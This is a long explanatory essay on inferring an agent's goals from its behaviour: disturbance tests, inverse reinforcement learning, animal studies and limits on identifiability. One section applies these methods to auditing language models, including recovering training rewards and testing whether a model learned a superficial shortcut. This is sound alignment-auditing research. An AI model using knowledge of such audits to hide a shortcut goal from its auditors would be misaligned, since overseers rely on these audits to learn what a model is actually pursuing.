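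Fielders may also combine the two methods. In *How soccer players head the ball*, another virtual-reality study, players' movements were evidence for feedback control, but the players also seemed to remember how the angle normally changes during a flight. *Computational elements of natural vision* describes a model that treats catching as optimal control under uncertainty. According to Aguado and López-Moliner, a fielder in this model relies more on prediction when there is little time to watch the ball. Fielders may use other information to decide whether to run at all, since Postma, Smith and colleagues (2017) concluded in *When a Fly Ball Is Out of Reach* that people do not use optical acceleration cancellation to judge whether they can catch a ball.

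### Why watching is not enough

Recording everything and looking for correlations can badly mislead an observer who cannot disturb the ball, because a good control system removes the correlations that would reveal the controlled variable.

Powers demonstrated the problem with three cursors that drifted across a screen, each pushed by its own slow disturbance. A person chose one cursor and used a handle to hold it still. The handle's correlation with the chosen cursor was typically about 0.1, while its correlation with that cursor's disturbance was about −0.995 for a cursor that moved in the same direction as the handle. Correlations alone would suggest that the disturbance was causing the hand movements and that the cursor hardly mattered, even though the person could see the cursor but not the disturbance.

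Kennaway found the same pattern in a simulation of an *integral controller*, which keeps adjusting its output for as long as any error remains. The simulation ran for 1,000 seconds with a fixed reference value:

| Pair of variables | Direct causal link? | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Output and controlled variable | Yes, in both directions | 0.002 |
| Disturbance and controlled variable | Yes | 0.043 |
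| Disturbance and output | No, only through the controlled variable | −0.999 |

Kennaway treats correlations below about 0.05 as indistinguishable from zero in these simulations. The two pairs of directly linked variables therefore show no detectable correlation, while two variables without a direct link are almost perfectly correlated. A longer recording would not help. A proportional controller like the heater leaves a small error that follows the disturbance, so a perfect thermometer could still reveal the connection. But measurement noise can easily hide it.

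An observer who can measure most of the disturbance may still fail to identify the controlled variable. In Kennaway's simulation, the output plus the disturbance equals the controlled variable exactly. When the observer could measure only 90% of the variation in the disturbance, the correlation between that sum and the controlled variable fell from 1 to 0.13, because the unmeasured disturbance was much larger than the tiny changes that remained in the controlled variable. Kennaway leaves open how much these effects distort real data, such as brain scans, but his results are a good reason not to conclude that an animal ignores a variable merely because its behaviour doesn't correlate with that variable.

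People who watch a control system can also mistake a side effect for its goal. In *Control blindness*, Willett, Marken and colleagues (2017) showed volunteers a video of two people drawing on a whiteboard, their pens joined by a knotted pair of rubber bands. The person on the left was trying to keep the knot over a dot. This required movements nearly equal and opposite to those of the person on the right, and these movements left a line that looked a bit like two boxing kangaroos.

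None of the 102 volunteers in the first study worked out the goal. Some thought the person on the left was drawing a kangaroo, a horse or a map of Crete. In an online version that mentioned the knot, 26 of 203 people who had not seen the demonstration before gave the right answer. In a third study, Willett and colleagues told 40 people to watch the knot and 39 to watch the pen. Five people in the first group and four in the second succeeded. The conspicuous drawing probably made this task unusually misleading, but the third study suggests that looking at the right object is not enough. A knot that stays still gives a viewer little reason to think anyone is keeping it there.

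Compensation can also hide how a control system works from someone who knows what it controls and can disturb it freely. *Dynamic compensation, parameter identifiability, and equivariances* (Sontag, 2017) analyses models of blood glucose in which a person's sensitivity to insulin eventually has no effect on how glucose responds to food. If that sensitivity halves, glucose runs high for a while, which makes the insulin-producing tissue grow until it releases twice as much insulin. The extra insulin makes up for the lower sensitivity, so every meal produces the same glucose curve as before.

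Sontag shows that this makes insulin sensitivity unidentifiable from meals and glucose readings alone, however many meals the experimenter tries. Measuring insulin would solve the problem. A record of the period when the tissue was still growing might also solve it because, as *Ideal adaptive control in biological systems* points out, a system that compensates after a period of adaptation can still have identifiable parameters. The disturbance test could still show that this body controls its glucose, even if it could not show how hard the insulin-producing tissue was working.

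### Governors that do not hold a constant speed

The test assumes that control systems keep variables steady, but many real systems do not keep them exactly constant. *Homeostasis and Causal Control* (Weinberger, 2025) examines the governor that James Watt used on steam engines. The engine spins two weights on hinged arms. When the engine speeds up, the arms swing outwards and partly close the steam valve, and when it slows down, they drop and open the valve.

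Weinberger explains that an engine with a governor settles at a slightly lower speed under a heavier load. The angle of the governor's arms depends on the engine's speed and sets the valve. If a heavier load left the speed unchanged, the arms would stay at the same angle and the engine would get no extra steam. Textbooks often say that the governor keeps the speed constant whatever the load. Weinberger concludes that this emphasis on constancy is misleading and that the governor's neglected function is to match the supply of steam to the load.

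This objection is fair against the claim that a controlled variable never changes, but the test instead compares the actual change with the change that would have occurred without control. The heater with a gain of 19 also let the room cool by half a degree, and the observer could detect its control because the room would otherwise have cooled by 10 degrees. Matching steam to load is also compatible with controlling speed, because the push of the steam must balance the load whenever an engine runs at any steady speed. The governor lets the engine reach this balance with only a small change in speed.

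Weinberger's objection is stronger against attempts to infer a system's reference value from where it settles. A proportional controller can settle at a different value for each disturbance, so no single resting value is its target. An integral controller, such as a car's cruise control, can return to the same speed after the road becomes steeper. Weinberger argues that such a device must keep track of its set point internally, whereas nothing inside Watt's governor corresponds to a desired speed.

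An observer can look for this difference by applying a constant disturbance and waiting. A complete return to the old value suggests integral control. A lasting shift does not rule out a stored reference value. The heater has one on its dial, yet the room stays half a degree below it throughout the cold spell.

### Untested guesses and further ends

The test can reject only the guesses that someone thinks of, and even a simple display allows many. Powers notes that a person with three cursors could keep two of them level, keep all three in a straight line, or make one swing slowly from side to side. In the last case no cursor would stay still, and an observer who tested only fixed positions might conclude that the person was controlling nothing. The person can control only what the handle affects. It moves the first and third cursors by the same amount in the same direction, so nobody could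 use it to control the distance between them.

A negative result also applies only to the conditions of the test. The disturbance may have been too fast or too strong for the system to oppose, or the reference value may have changed, as it does in an iguana with a fever.

Even when this method correctly identifies the controlled variable, it does not explain why the system controls it. No disturbance to a thermostat's sensor would reveal why people bought the thermostat, and finding the variable that a living thing controls does not show why natural selection favoured controlling it.

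The same limit applies to a person's motives. The person in the rubber-band video kept the knot over the dot because the demonstrator told them to. Someone else might do it to win a bet, and would oppose every pull on the knot in the same way. To tell the two apart, an observer would have to change something other than the knot's position, for instance by cancelling the bet.

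## Inverse reinforcement learning and the rewards that fit the same behaviour

The disturbance test suits a system that holds a quantity steady, but much behaviour is a series of steps towards something the agent does not yet have. An observer may also have only a record of those steps and be unable to interfere. *Inverse reinforcement learning* is a family of methods that infer from such a record a reward function that would make the behaviour sensible.

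Engineers often use these methods because they cannot write down the reward function. Abbeel and Ng, in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of driving, where it is hard to specify how much weight each consideration should get. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and use an expert's demonstrations to learn the task. An engineer may be satisfied with any reward function that produces good driving, but a biologist who wants to know what an animal is trying to achieve needs to identify the animal's actual reward function.

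The observer also needs a model of the environment and an assumption about how well the agent chooses. Most work also assumes that the observer already knows which part of the scene is the agent. Kuhn, Pang and Chauhan (2026) try to do without this assumption in *Artificial Empathy*. In a small grid world, their system learned to imitate an agent heading for one edge, despite a decoy that moved at random.

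### Three goals in one corridor

A corridor has five cells, numbered from left to right, with a coin in cell 5. An agent can step left or right, and a step into a wall leaves it where it is. A run ends when the agent reaches the coin. Wherever it starts, this agent walks right until it reaches the coin.

The system may be trying to get the coin, reach the right end, or get away from the left end. A longer record of its behaviour will not show which, because all three goals lead to the same walk from every cell.

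Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell worked out which reward functions fit a policy in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, state the condition as follows. A policy π is optimal for a reward function *R* if and only if, for every action *a*,

(*P*π − *P*ₐ)(*I* − γ*P*π)⁻¹*R* ≥ 0

Here *R* is a list of rewards, one for each state. *P*π is a table of the chances of moving from one state to another under the policy, *P*ₐ is the same table for an agent that takes action *a*, and *I* is the identity matrix. The expression (*I* − γ*P*π)⁻¹*R* gives the value of each state, which is the total discounted reward from there on if the agent follows its policy. The condition therefore requires that, in every state, the policy's next step leads to at least as much value as any other step.

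In the corridor, suppose the coin is worth 1 and γ is 0.9. Cell 5 then has a value of 1, cell 4 has 0.9, cell 3 has 0.81 and cell 2 has 0.729. An agent in cell 3 can step right to a value of 0.9 or left to a value of 0.729, so walking right passes the test there, and it passes in the other cells too. Walking right also passes if the reward is −1 in cell 1 and 0 everywhere else. It leads away from the penalty, and in cells 3 and 4 stepping left and stepping right are equally good.

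A reward of 0 in every cell also satisfies the condition, because it makes the left side 0. It does so for any policy in any environment. If an agent wants nothing, no action is worse than another, so whatever it does is optimal. Amin and Singh point out that no further experiments can rule out this solution.

### Choosing among the rewards that fit

Ng and Russell proposed choosing the reward function that most favours the agent's actions over the alternatives. For each candidate function, the observer calculates the difference in value between the agent's action and the next best one in every state. The observer adds up these differences, subtracts a penalty for large or numerous rewards, and chooses the function with the highest result. This *maximum-margin* rule excludes the zero reward, whose differences are all 0.

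But the rule's choice can depend on things unrelated to the evidence. In the corridor, the differences add up to about 0.59 for a coin worth 1. They add up to 2 for a penalty of 1 in cell 1, because the penalty makes a wrong step in cell 1 or 2 much worse than the right one. The rule would therefore select the penalty and imply that the agent is avoiding the left end. If the agent could stay in cell 5 and collect the reward at every step, the rule would select the coin instead, although the agent would still walk right from every other cell.

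Another approach drops the assumption that the agent always takes the best action. It supposes that better actions are more likely:

*P*(*a* | *s*) ∝ exp(β*Q*(*s*, *a*))

*Q*(*s*, *a*) is the total discounted reward from taking action *a* in state *s* and choosing optimally afterwards. β measures how reliably the agent picks the better action. At β = 0 it acts at random, and when β is large it almost always takes the best action. Researchers call such an agent *Boltzmann-rational*.

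Suppose β is 2 and, under each hypothesis, a step in the favoured direction is worth 1 more than a step in the other. The agent then takes the favoured step with probability e²/(e² + 1), or about 88%. With a reward of 0 everywhere, the probability is 50%, so ten steps to the right are about 290 times less likely. A penalty in cell 1 alone also fits poorly, because it gives an agent in cell 4 no reason to prefer the right. "Avoids the left end" remains a serious rival only if every step away from that end is worth something. The rule thus distinguishes rewards that make the observed behaviour better than the alternatives from rewards that make it only equally good.

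The three remaining hypotheses still make the same predictions while the coin stays in cell 5. Now move the coin to cell 3 and start the agent in cell 4:

| Hypothesis | Coin in cell 5, agent in cell 4 | Coin in cell 3, agent in cell 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Wants the coin | Right, 88% | Left, 88% |
| Wants the right end | Right, 88% | Right, 88% |
| Avoids the left end | Right, 88% | Right, 88% |

A step to the left favours the coin over either alternative by e² to 1, or about 7.4 to 1. Three runs with the same result favour it by about 400 to 1. Researchers have run a very similar test on agents trained in a video game called CoinRun.

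If the agent steps right, the coin hypothesis becomes less likely, but the other two remain equally likely. To distinguish them, an experimenter could remove the coin and open a side passage four cells long from cell 3. The far end of the passage is six steps from the left end, while cell 5 is only four steps away. An agent that wants to be far from the left end should turn into the passage, and one that wants the right end should walk past it.

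*Bayesian* inverse reinforcement learning, which Deepak Ramachandran and Eyal Amir introduced in 2007, combines these likelihoods with a prior probability for each reward function. If the three hypotheses start at one third each, their probabilities don't change while the coin is in cell 5. After one leftward step in the new arrangement, the probability of "wants the coin" rises to 79%, and after three it exceeds 99%. These probabilities show how much is still uncertain, which a single best answer would not show.

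The result depends on the prior. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, prove that treating all rewards between −1 and 1 as equally likely can favour certain behaviour before the observer has seen any, because in some environments one policy is optimal under more of those reward functions than another.

The *maximum causal entropy* approach is the most popular version, according to *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022). It assumes that the agent maximises its reward plus a bonus, with weight α, for keeping its actions random. The resulting policy again follows the exponential rule, with β = 1/α. But *Q* now accounts for the agent's future randomness, whereas a Boltzmann-rational agent values each action as if it would make no more mistakes.

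*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) illustrates the difference with two train journeys. One is direct, and the other is slightly faster if the traveller catches every connection. A traveller who sometimes makes mistakes has reason to take the direct train, even though a perfect traveller would not. Both versions treat errors as random noise around good planning, which describes many human mistakes poorly.

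### Constants, potentials and unvisited states

Even a perfect record of the policy leaves some ambiguity about the rewards, and part of it concerns only their units. Amin and Singh show that in tasks that never end, multiplying every reward by the same positive number, or adding the same number to every reward, leaves the optimal policies unchanged in every environment. For example, rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 describe the same wants as rewards of 0, ⅓, ⅔ and 1. Under the exponential rule, doubling the rewards has the same effect as doubling β, so observers can work out the scale of the rewards if they know β, but not otherwise.

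Adding a constant to the reward can change which behaviour is best in a task that ends. If the agent received an extra reward of 1 for each step in the corridor, it would do better to stay there than to take the coin and finish.

*Potential shaping* is harder to spot. Choose any number Φ(*s*) for each state, with 0 for a state that ends the task, and change the reward for each step from *s* to *s*′ as follows:

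*R*′(*s*, *a*, *s*′) = *R*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) + γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*)

The additions cancel along any route. What the agent gains on entering a state, it gives back on leaving, and only the potential of the starting state remains. Since every route from the same start loses the same amount, the agent ranks the routes as before. (Adding a constant *c* is a special case, with Φ = −*c*/(1 − γ) in every state. A task that ends rules this out, because the potential must be 0 there.)

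For example, let Φ be 1 in cell 3, 2 in cell 4 and 0 elsewhere, with γ = 0.9. The step from cell 3 to cell 4 used to pay nothing and now pays 0.9 × 2 − 1 = 0.8. The step onto the coin used to pay 1 and now pays 1 + 0 − 2 = −1. Counting the first step's reward in full, two routes from cell 3 compare like this:

| Route from cell 3 | Original total | Total after shaping |
|---|---|---|
| Straight to the coin | 0.9 | −0.1 |
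| One step left, then to the coin | 0.729 | −0.271 |

Shaping lowers both totals by 1, so the agent still goes straight to the coin. Anyone who read the new rewards one at a time would conclude that the agent likes cell 4 and hates the coin. The individual numbers in a recovered reward function can therefore be very misleading about what an agent wants.

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) prove that for both versions of the exponential rule, the policy determines the reward up to potential shaping and one other change. The other change shifts reward between the possible outcomes of an action while keeping the average the same. For example, if a step leads to one of two rooms with equal chance, prizes of 1 in each room produce the same choices as prizes of 2 in the first and 0 in the second,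 because both average 1.

A record of behaviour also leaves the reward uncertain in places the agent never goes. If the agent always starts in cell 3 and walks right, there could be a second, smaller coin in cell 1. Fetching it first would delay the main coin by four steps, so the agent will ignore it if it is worth less than 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 0.34. If it were worth more, the agent would go left first. As Skalse and colleagues explain, the reward in unvisited states can vary greatly, but only within limits. A noisy agent's behaviour reveals more about these rewards than a perfect agent's, because a noisy agent eventually visits every cell it can reach.

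None of this matters much to someone who uses the reward function in the environment where they learned it. Skalse and Abate show that if the exponential rule describes the agent, every reward function that fits the agent's behaviour ranks all policies correctly in that environment. That is enough for imitation, which *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) describes as the objective of most earlier work.

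But an observer usually wants to know an agent's goal to predict what it will do under other conditions, where the guarantee fails. An agent with γ = 0.5 that is given the reshaped corridor rewards will never take the coin. From cell 4, taking the coin is worth −1, while stepping back and forth between cells 3 and 4 forever is worth about −0.93. In the example with two rooms, if the chance of the first room rises from 50% to 90%, one set of prizes is still worth 1 on average but the other is now worth 1.8.

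Skalse and Abate prove that, in environments where actions make a difference, any change in the discount factor or the effects of actions, however small, permits errors as large as their measure allows. This worst-case result shows that some reward function fits the data and then fails badly, but a sensible algorithm might not pick it. The result for changed effects also assumes that the reward can depend on where a step happens to lead. An observer with good grounds for assuming simpler rewards, such as one fixed value per cell, faces less ambiguity.

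### Learning from more than one environment

Moving the coin distinguished between hypotheses that watching alone never could, and Amin and Singh turned this idea into a general method. They separate ambiguity due to the choice of units for reward from ambiguity due to a poor choice of experiment. An experimenter who can rearrange the environment at will can eliminate the second kind, but the first will always remain.

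In their procedure, the agent first chooses between pairs of states, as in a knockout tournament, until the experimenter has found the agent's favourite and least favourite. Then, for each other state, the agent chooses between keeping that state for certain and accepting a gamble between the favourite and the least favourite. If it is indifferent when the chance of the favourite is 30%, the state is worth 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. Each experiment can test many states at once and halves the range of possible values for each, so ten rounds of gambles are enough to fix every value to within about 0.001.

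No one can offer a mouse such gambles over every place in a maze, so Amin and Singh also considered an experimenter who can only add and remove walls. Suppose an agent in an open grid always takes the shortest path to a square x. It may want only x, or it may also like another square y that it sometimes passes on the way. In one of their examples, adding walls shows that the agent goes to y when y is at most 4 steps away and x is at least 11 steps away. If the agent stays where it arrives and has a discount factor of 0.9, choosing y at 4 steps over x at 11 implies that y is worth at least 0.9⁷ times as much as x, or about 48%.

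The method was tested on simulated 10 × 10 mazes in which one square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had none. With only one maze, even the best of many attempts misjudged the reward of some square by more than 5 on average.

Choosing the mazes well also reduces the number of recorded journeys needed. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an algorithm that picks the next maze from a set of 100 according to how much it should reveal. The algorithm learned as much from 20 journeys as a method that took the mazes in turn learned from 100. It often chose mazes in which walls blocked every goal. When the rest of such a maze is open, the simulated agent moves about evenly, which shows that it has no preference among the squares it can reach.

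Cao, Cohen and Szpruch show in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that, when agents follow the maximum-entropy rule, an observer can recover the reward up to a constant from two agents that share it but discount the future differently, or from one agent in sufficiently different environments. The corridor suggests why. A potential that cancels at γ = 0.9 changes the behaviour at γ = 0.5, so a reward function that includes it cannot fit both agents.

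Adding another kind of data may reduce the ambiguity less than one would hope. Skalse and colleagues prove that combining two sources helps whenever each rules out rewards that the other allows. But they also find that most of the common sources leave similar ambiguities in a fixed environment, and they suggest collecting data from several environments.

### Acting on the average of the rewards that fit

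Sometimes people must act without being able to run more experiments. For example, an engineer may have recordings of an expert in a simulator and need a robot to do the same job in a real building. Lazzati and Metelli write that the usual options are to pick any reward function that fits the recordings and hope it is right, or to guard against the worst one that fits, which may be far too cautious.

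One proposal is to choose actions using the reward at the centre of the set of rewards that fit the expert's behaviour, with the set's boundaries chosen so that they don't favour any policy. If the expert was optimal and always took the same action in each state, this central reward is 1 for the expert's action in each state the expert visited and 0 for every other action there. If the expert followed the maximum-entropy rule and could reach every state, the central reward for an action is the logarithm of the probability that the expert took it in that state.

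In the corridor, the centre rewards stepping right in every cell, wherever the coin is. With the coin in cell 3 and the agent in cell 4, it would send the agent away from the coin. When Lazzati and Metelli reversed the direction keys in a simulated 10 × 10 grid, their method still favoured the expert's key presses in the cells the expert had visited. A planner with a particular cell as its goal would have pressed the opposite keys. Averaging is a defensible way to act without more information, but it comes close to copying the behaviour, and the result is not a discovery about the expert's goal.

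### Worms on a temperature gradient

One early application of inverse reinforcement learning was teaching a computer to fly a radio-controlled helicopter from a human expert's control movements. Yamaguchi, Naoki and colleagues (2018), in *Identification of animal behavioral strategies by inverse reinforcement learning*, applied the method to *C. elegans*, a tiny worm with a well-mapped nervous system. These worms tend to return to the temperature at which they grew up with food, but they avoid a temperature at which they have starved.

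The researchers raised worms at 20 °C and placed 80 to 150 at a time on plates that were warmer at one end. The plates ranged from 14 to 20 °C, 17 to 23 °C or 20 to 26 °C, and software tracked each worm for an hour. The researchers described a worm's state by the temperature and how fast it was changing, since a worm has no map of the plate. They also allowed for momentum, by assuming that a worm with no preferences would roughly keep going as it was:

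π(*s*′ | *s*) ∝ *p*(*s*′ | *s*) exp(*v*(*s*′))

Here *p* is the probability that an indifferent worm would move from state *s* to *s*′, and *v* is the value of the new state. This rule is related to the exponential rule, with the worm's preferences adjusting the probabilities set by its body.

For well-fed worms, the estimated value was highest at a steady 20 °C. The worms favoured warming below that temperature and cooling above it. They also tended to keep moving along a line of constant temperature. A model with both temperature and its rate of change predicted new data significantly better than one with temperature alone. Starved worms avoided 20 °C and seemed to use only the temperature itself. Worms without a pair of heat-sensing neurons called AFD moved towards the cold and no longer used the rate of change, whereas worms without another type of neuron, AWC, behaved normally.

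This tells us more than where the worms ended up, because several strategies could have brought a fed worm to 20 °C. The result for AFD is especially good evidence, since earlier recordings had shown that these neurons respond to changes in temperature. However, the researchers had included the rate of change in the model because of those recordings, and the method can only estimate the importance of quantities included in the model. All the worms had also grown up at 20 °C, so the fed worms' movements alone could not show whether they were seeking 20 °C or the temperature where they had been fed. To distinguish the two, the researchers relied on earlier studies and the contrast with starved worms.

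### Mice whose goals switch

A single reward function can be too simple for an animal that wants different things at different times. In one widely used dataset, ten thirsty mice explored a dark labyrinth with 127 locations for seven hours. Water was available at one location, at most once every 90 seconds. A mouse that has just drunk gains nothing by waiting at the spout, so it leaves. If the model gives each location a fixed reward, the mouse's departure looks like evidence that it doesn't want water.

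*Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (2026) describes a method that fits several reward functions to these mice and learns how past events affect the switches between them. When the model had three reward functions, they corresponded to finding water, going home and exploring. Adding more hardly improved its predictions of new data. This is some evidence for three patterns of behaviour, but it doesn't prove that a mouse has three goals. A single reward function might fit the behaviour as well if the state included the mouse's thirst and the time since its last drink.

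Independent brain measurements could help check such inferences. *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports a test of this in mice that wandered around an arena with no explicit reward. The researchers split the behaviour into short units such as sniffing and grooming, inferred rewards from 159 sequences, and compared them with measured dopamine, a chemical that carries reward-related signals in the brain. The correlation between average inferred reward and average dopamine was about 0.3. This suggests the inferred rewards are not arbitrary, but they account for only about 9% of the variation in average dopamine.

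### Recovering a language model's training reward

Language models have one advantage as subjects. An observer with access to a model can read off the probability of each possible answer, instead of estimating it from a sample of behaviour. Developers commonly train these models to score well on a reward while penalising them for drifting too far from an earlier version. The best policy for that combined objective has a familiar form:

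π(*y* | *x*) ∝ π₀(*y* | *x*) exp(β*r*(*x*, *y*))

Here *x* is the prompt, *y* is an answer, *r* is the reward, and π₀ is the earlier model, which plays the same part as momentum does for the worm. Rafailov and colleagues used this relation to train models in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), but it can also be used in reverse, to infer rewards from how training changed a model's probabilities. Suppose training raises the probability of one answer from 1% to 4% and lowers that of another from 10% to 5%. The first is now 4 times as likely and the second half as likely, so the first answer's reward is higher by (ln 8)/β, or about 1.04 if β is 2.

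This calculation requires the earlier model, and it assumes that training reached the best policy, which may not happen in practice. It also cannot show how rewards compare between prompts, because adding the same amount to the reward of every answer to a prompt leaves the probabilities unchanged.

In *Insights from the Inverse* (2024), Joselowitz and colleagues used inverse reinforcement learning to recover rewards from the behaviour of language models trained to avoid toxic text. Their best recovered reward model agreed with human preferences in more than 80% of cases. New models trained on recovered rewards did about as well as the originals on toxicity tests, or better. But many reward functions would pass that check, since any that fits the behaviour should reproduce it on similar prompts. The researchers also found that more than one reward function fit their data.

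Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, therefore estimate a probability distribution over reward functions for a model trained in this way. They narrow the distribution by adding evidence in rounds, and use the remaining uncertainty to flag unfamiliar prompts and signs that the inferred reward depends on a superficial shortcut.

A shortcut of that kind is another example of the coin problem. A model might have learned to avoid insulting people, or only to avoid a list of offensive words, and its answers would be equally polite on most prompts either way. To test which it learned, an auditor could ask for a cruel remark that contains none of the listed words, and for a dictionary entry that has to quote one. If the model refuses the first request and fulfils the second, that is evidence against the word list. The test would not show whether the model's goal is the welfare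 of the people it might insult or the score that such answers earned in training.

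## Separating goals from beliefs and from mistakes

Behaviour depends on goals, beliefs and planning skill together, so an observer who is unsure of all three can explain the same step by changing any one of them. In the corridor test, an agent walked right from cell 4 when the coin was in cell 3. The observer could treat this as evidence that the agent did not want the coin by assuming that it knew its surroundings and usually chose well. Without those assumptions, the agent could have wanted the coin but believed it was still in cell 5, or known where it was but confused left with right.

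### A policy as a planner applied to a reward

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, treat everything that turns an agent's wants into behaviour as one function, the planner *p*. It takes a reward function *R* and produces a policy π:

*p*(*R*) = π

The planner *p* includes the agent's skill, biases and forgetfulness. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer knows the environment perfectly and knows what the agent would do in every state. The observer only has to work out which planner and reward function produced the policy.

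Their first theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward into that policy. To prove this, let *p* be the planner that produces the policy π whatever the reward, so *p*(*R*) = π for every *R*. An agent that always walks right along the corridor may want the coin, want to avoid it or want to stand in cell 2, if its planner sends it right whatever the reward.

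A helper who acts on a guess about *R* can therefore do badly. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a result by Tom Everitt and colleagues about the gap between what a policy achieves and the most any policy could achieve. Whatever the helper does, there is some reward function for which this gap is at least half the largest gap possible across all policies and reward functions.

Watching the agent in more environments does not solve the problem here, although it did for Amin and Singh. Their method relied on the agent choosing optimally. Without that assumption, a planner that ignores rewards can still produce whatever the agent does in each new corridor.

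### Why a preference for simple explanations is not enough

The obvious reply is that a planner that ignores every reward is a contrived explanation, and that we should prefer simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann answer that the contrived explanations are simple. They describe three "degenerate" pairs that fit any policy π:

| Pair | Planner | Reward function |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | Follows π whatever the reward | 0 for everything |
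| Greedy | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for doing what π does, 0 for anything else |
| Anti-greedy | Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for doing what π does, 0 for anything else |

Under the greedy pair, the agent wants only to do what it does, so someone who loses at chess wanted to make exactly those moves. The anti-greedy pair reverses the signs of both the planner and the reward, and the same reversal works on any explanation. If "she wants to win and plays fairly well" fits a chess player's moves, so does "she wants to lose and is fairly bad at losing".

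To measure simplicity, Armstrong and Mindermann use Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of something. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Anyone who has a planner and a reward function can get the policy by applying one to the other, which takes a short instruction. The policy therefore cannot be much more complex than the simplest pair that fits it.
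2. Each degenerate pair needs little more than the policy. The greedy pair, for example, adds only a search for the largest number.
3. The degenerate pairs are therefore about as simple as any pair that fits.
4. A sensible explanation must also specify which of the agent's actions are mistakes and how bad they are, and the policy does not contain this information.
5. A preference for simplicity therefore favours the degenerate pairs over the sensible explanation.

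Suppose the simplest pair takes 10,000 bits to describe, the greedy pair 10,050 and the sensible explanation 11,000. If each extra bit halves an explanation's prior probability, the greedy pair starts out 2⁹⁵⁰ times more probable than the sensible one. No observation can change that ratio, because both predict the same behaviour.

Some steps of the argument are better established than others. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the three pairs fit any policy. Their proof that these pairs are among the simplest depends on the programming language, since someone could invent a language in which the sensible explanation is the single symbol 0 and every other explanation is extremely long. They therefore assume a "reasonable" language, in which a few basic operations, such as applying a planner to a reward or reversing both signs, add at most *c* bits. The degenerate pairs are then within *c*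 bits of the simplest, and reversing both signs changes an explanation's length by no more than that. How small *c* has to be is a matter of intuition.

A reviewer for NIPS (2018), the machine-learning conference that published the paper, objected that a similar constant in the submitted draft could be large, which would make the result less impressive. This is a fair worry, because a constant of even 20 bits changes the prior probability by a factor of about a million.

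Step 4 is a conjecture that Armstrong and Mindermann support with informal arguments. One concerns anchoring, the tendency of irrelevant numbers to affect people's judgements. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, apparently more for chocolate than for wine. A full account of a shopper's wants and mistakes would have to include the size of each of these effects. People also disagree about what counts as a mistake. In studies of the Allais paradox, a puzzle about choosing between gambles, participants disagreed about which choice was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument.

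The conjecture is plausible, but part of the problem would remain even if it were false. Even if the sensible explanation were the simplest, its mirror image would be about as simple, so an observer relying on simplicity would have little reason to prefer "she wants to win" to "she wants to lose".

### Assumptions about how agents plan

People often agree when they judge each other's motives. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share *normative assumptions* about which wants are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour, and that they could not have learned these assumptions from observation alone. Most inverse reinforcement learning relies on the strong normative assumption that the agent chooses well apart from random errors. This excludes the indifferent planner and the player who is trying to lose, but it can mislead an observer when the agent's mistakes follow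 a pattern.

*Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents*, by Alanqary, Lin and colleagues, describes an agent in a maze that wants one of three coloured gems. Some of the gems are behind locked doors, and each key works only once. In one run, the agent uses a key on the first of two doors in front of the red gem, without fetching the other keys, and gets stuck at the second door. People who watched guessed that it wanted the red gem as soon as it opened the first door. But at that moment a Boltzmann-rational model assigned a lower probability to the red gem and a higher one to the yellow gem, the only one still within reach, because an agent that planned well would not have locked itself out of the red gem.

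Alanqary and colleagues' own model assumes that agents plan only a few steps ahead and sometimes make mistakes. Across 16 runs, its guesses correlated at 0.88 with those of 18 people. In a second experiment, agents stacked lettered blocks to spell words and sometimes got the letters in the wrong order, as in "cwoer" for "cower". A version of the model that allowed for this confusion correlated at 0.89 with people's guesses. The researchers adjusted each model's settings to match people's answers for each run, so these figures overstate how well all the models match people's guesses. The comparison still shows that an observer can recognise a failed attempt if they know what kind of failure to expect.

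Other researchers have modelled well-known human biases, such as taking risk into account or being especially impatient about short delays. In 2019 Rohin Shah and colleagues tried to learn the planner from data instead. According to Armstrong and Mindermann, this work assumed that the planner was close to noisily rational, and also trained a model of planning under supervision. Skalse and Abate report that the approach met significant practical difficulties. It doesn't contradict the theorem, because its assumptions about the planner supply information that observation cannot.

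### When the assumed planner is slightly wrong

No model of human planning will be exactly right, so it matters how much a small error in the model distorts the inferred goal. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) works out which errors each standard assumption can tolerate, and shows that the assumption of a perfectly optimal agent tolerates none.

The Boltzmann-rational assumption is more robust to error. Suppose the agent takes every action at least occasionally and takes the best action most often, but its error rate varies from place to place in a way the observer has not modelled. The inferred reward will still have the right optimal policies, but it may not rank the other policies correctly. To rank them all correctly, the observer can safely be wrong only about β, the agent's overall reliability, which affects just the scale of the inferred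 rewards.

Both results require the right discount factor and a correct model of what each action does. Skalse and Abate's *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) proves that a slight error in either can do more than slight harm, though they had presumed otherwise in 2022. They measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale where 0 means they rank all policies alike, 1 means they rank them in opposite orders, and about 0.5 is typical of unrelated rewards. Any error in the discount factor, however small, can produce a distance of about 0.5.

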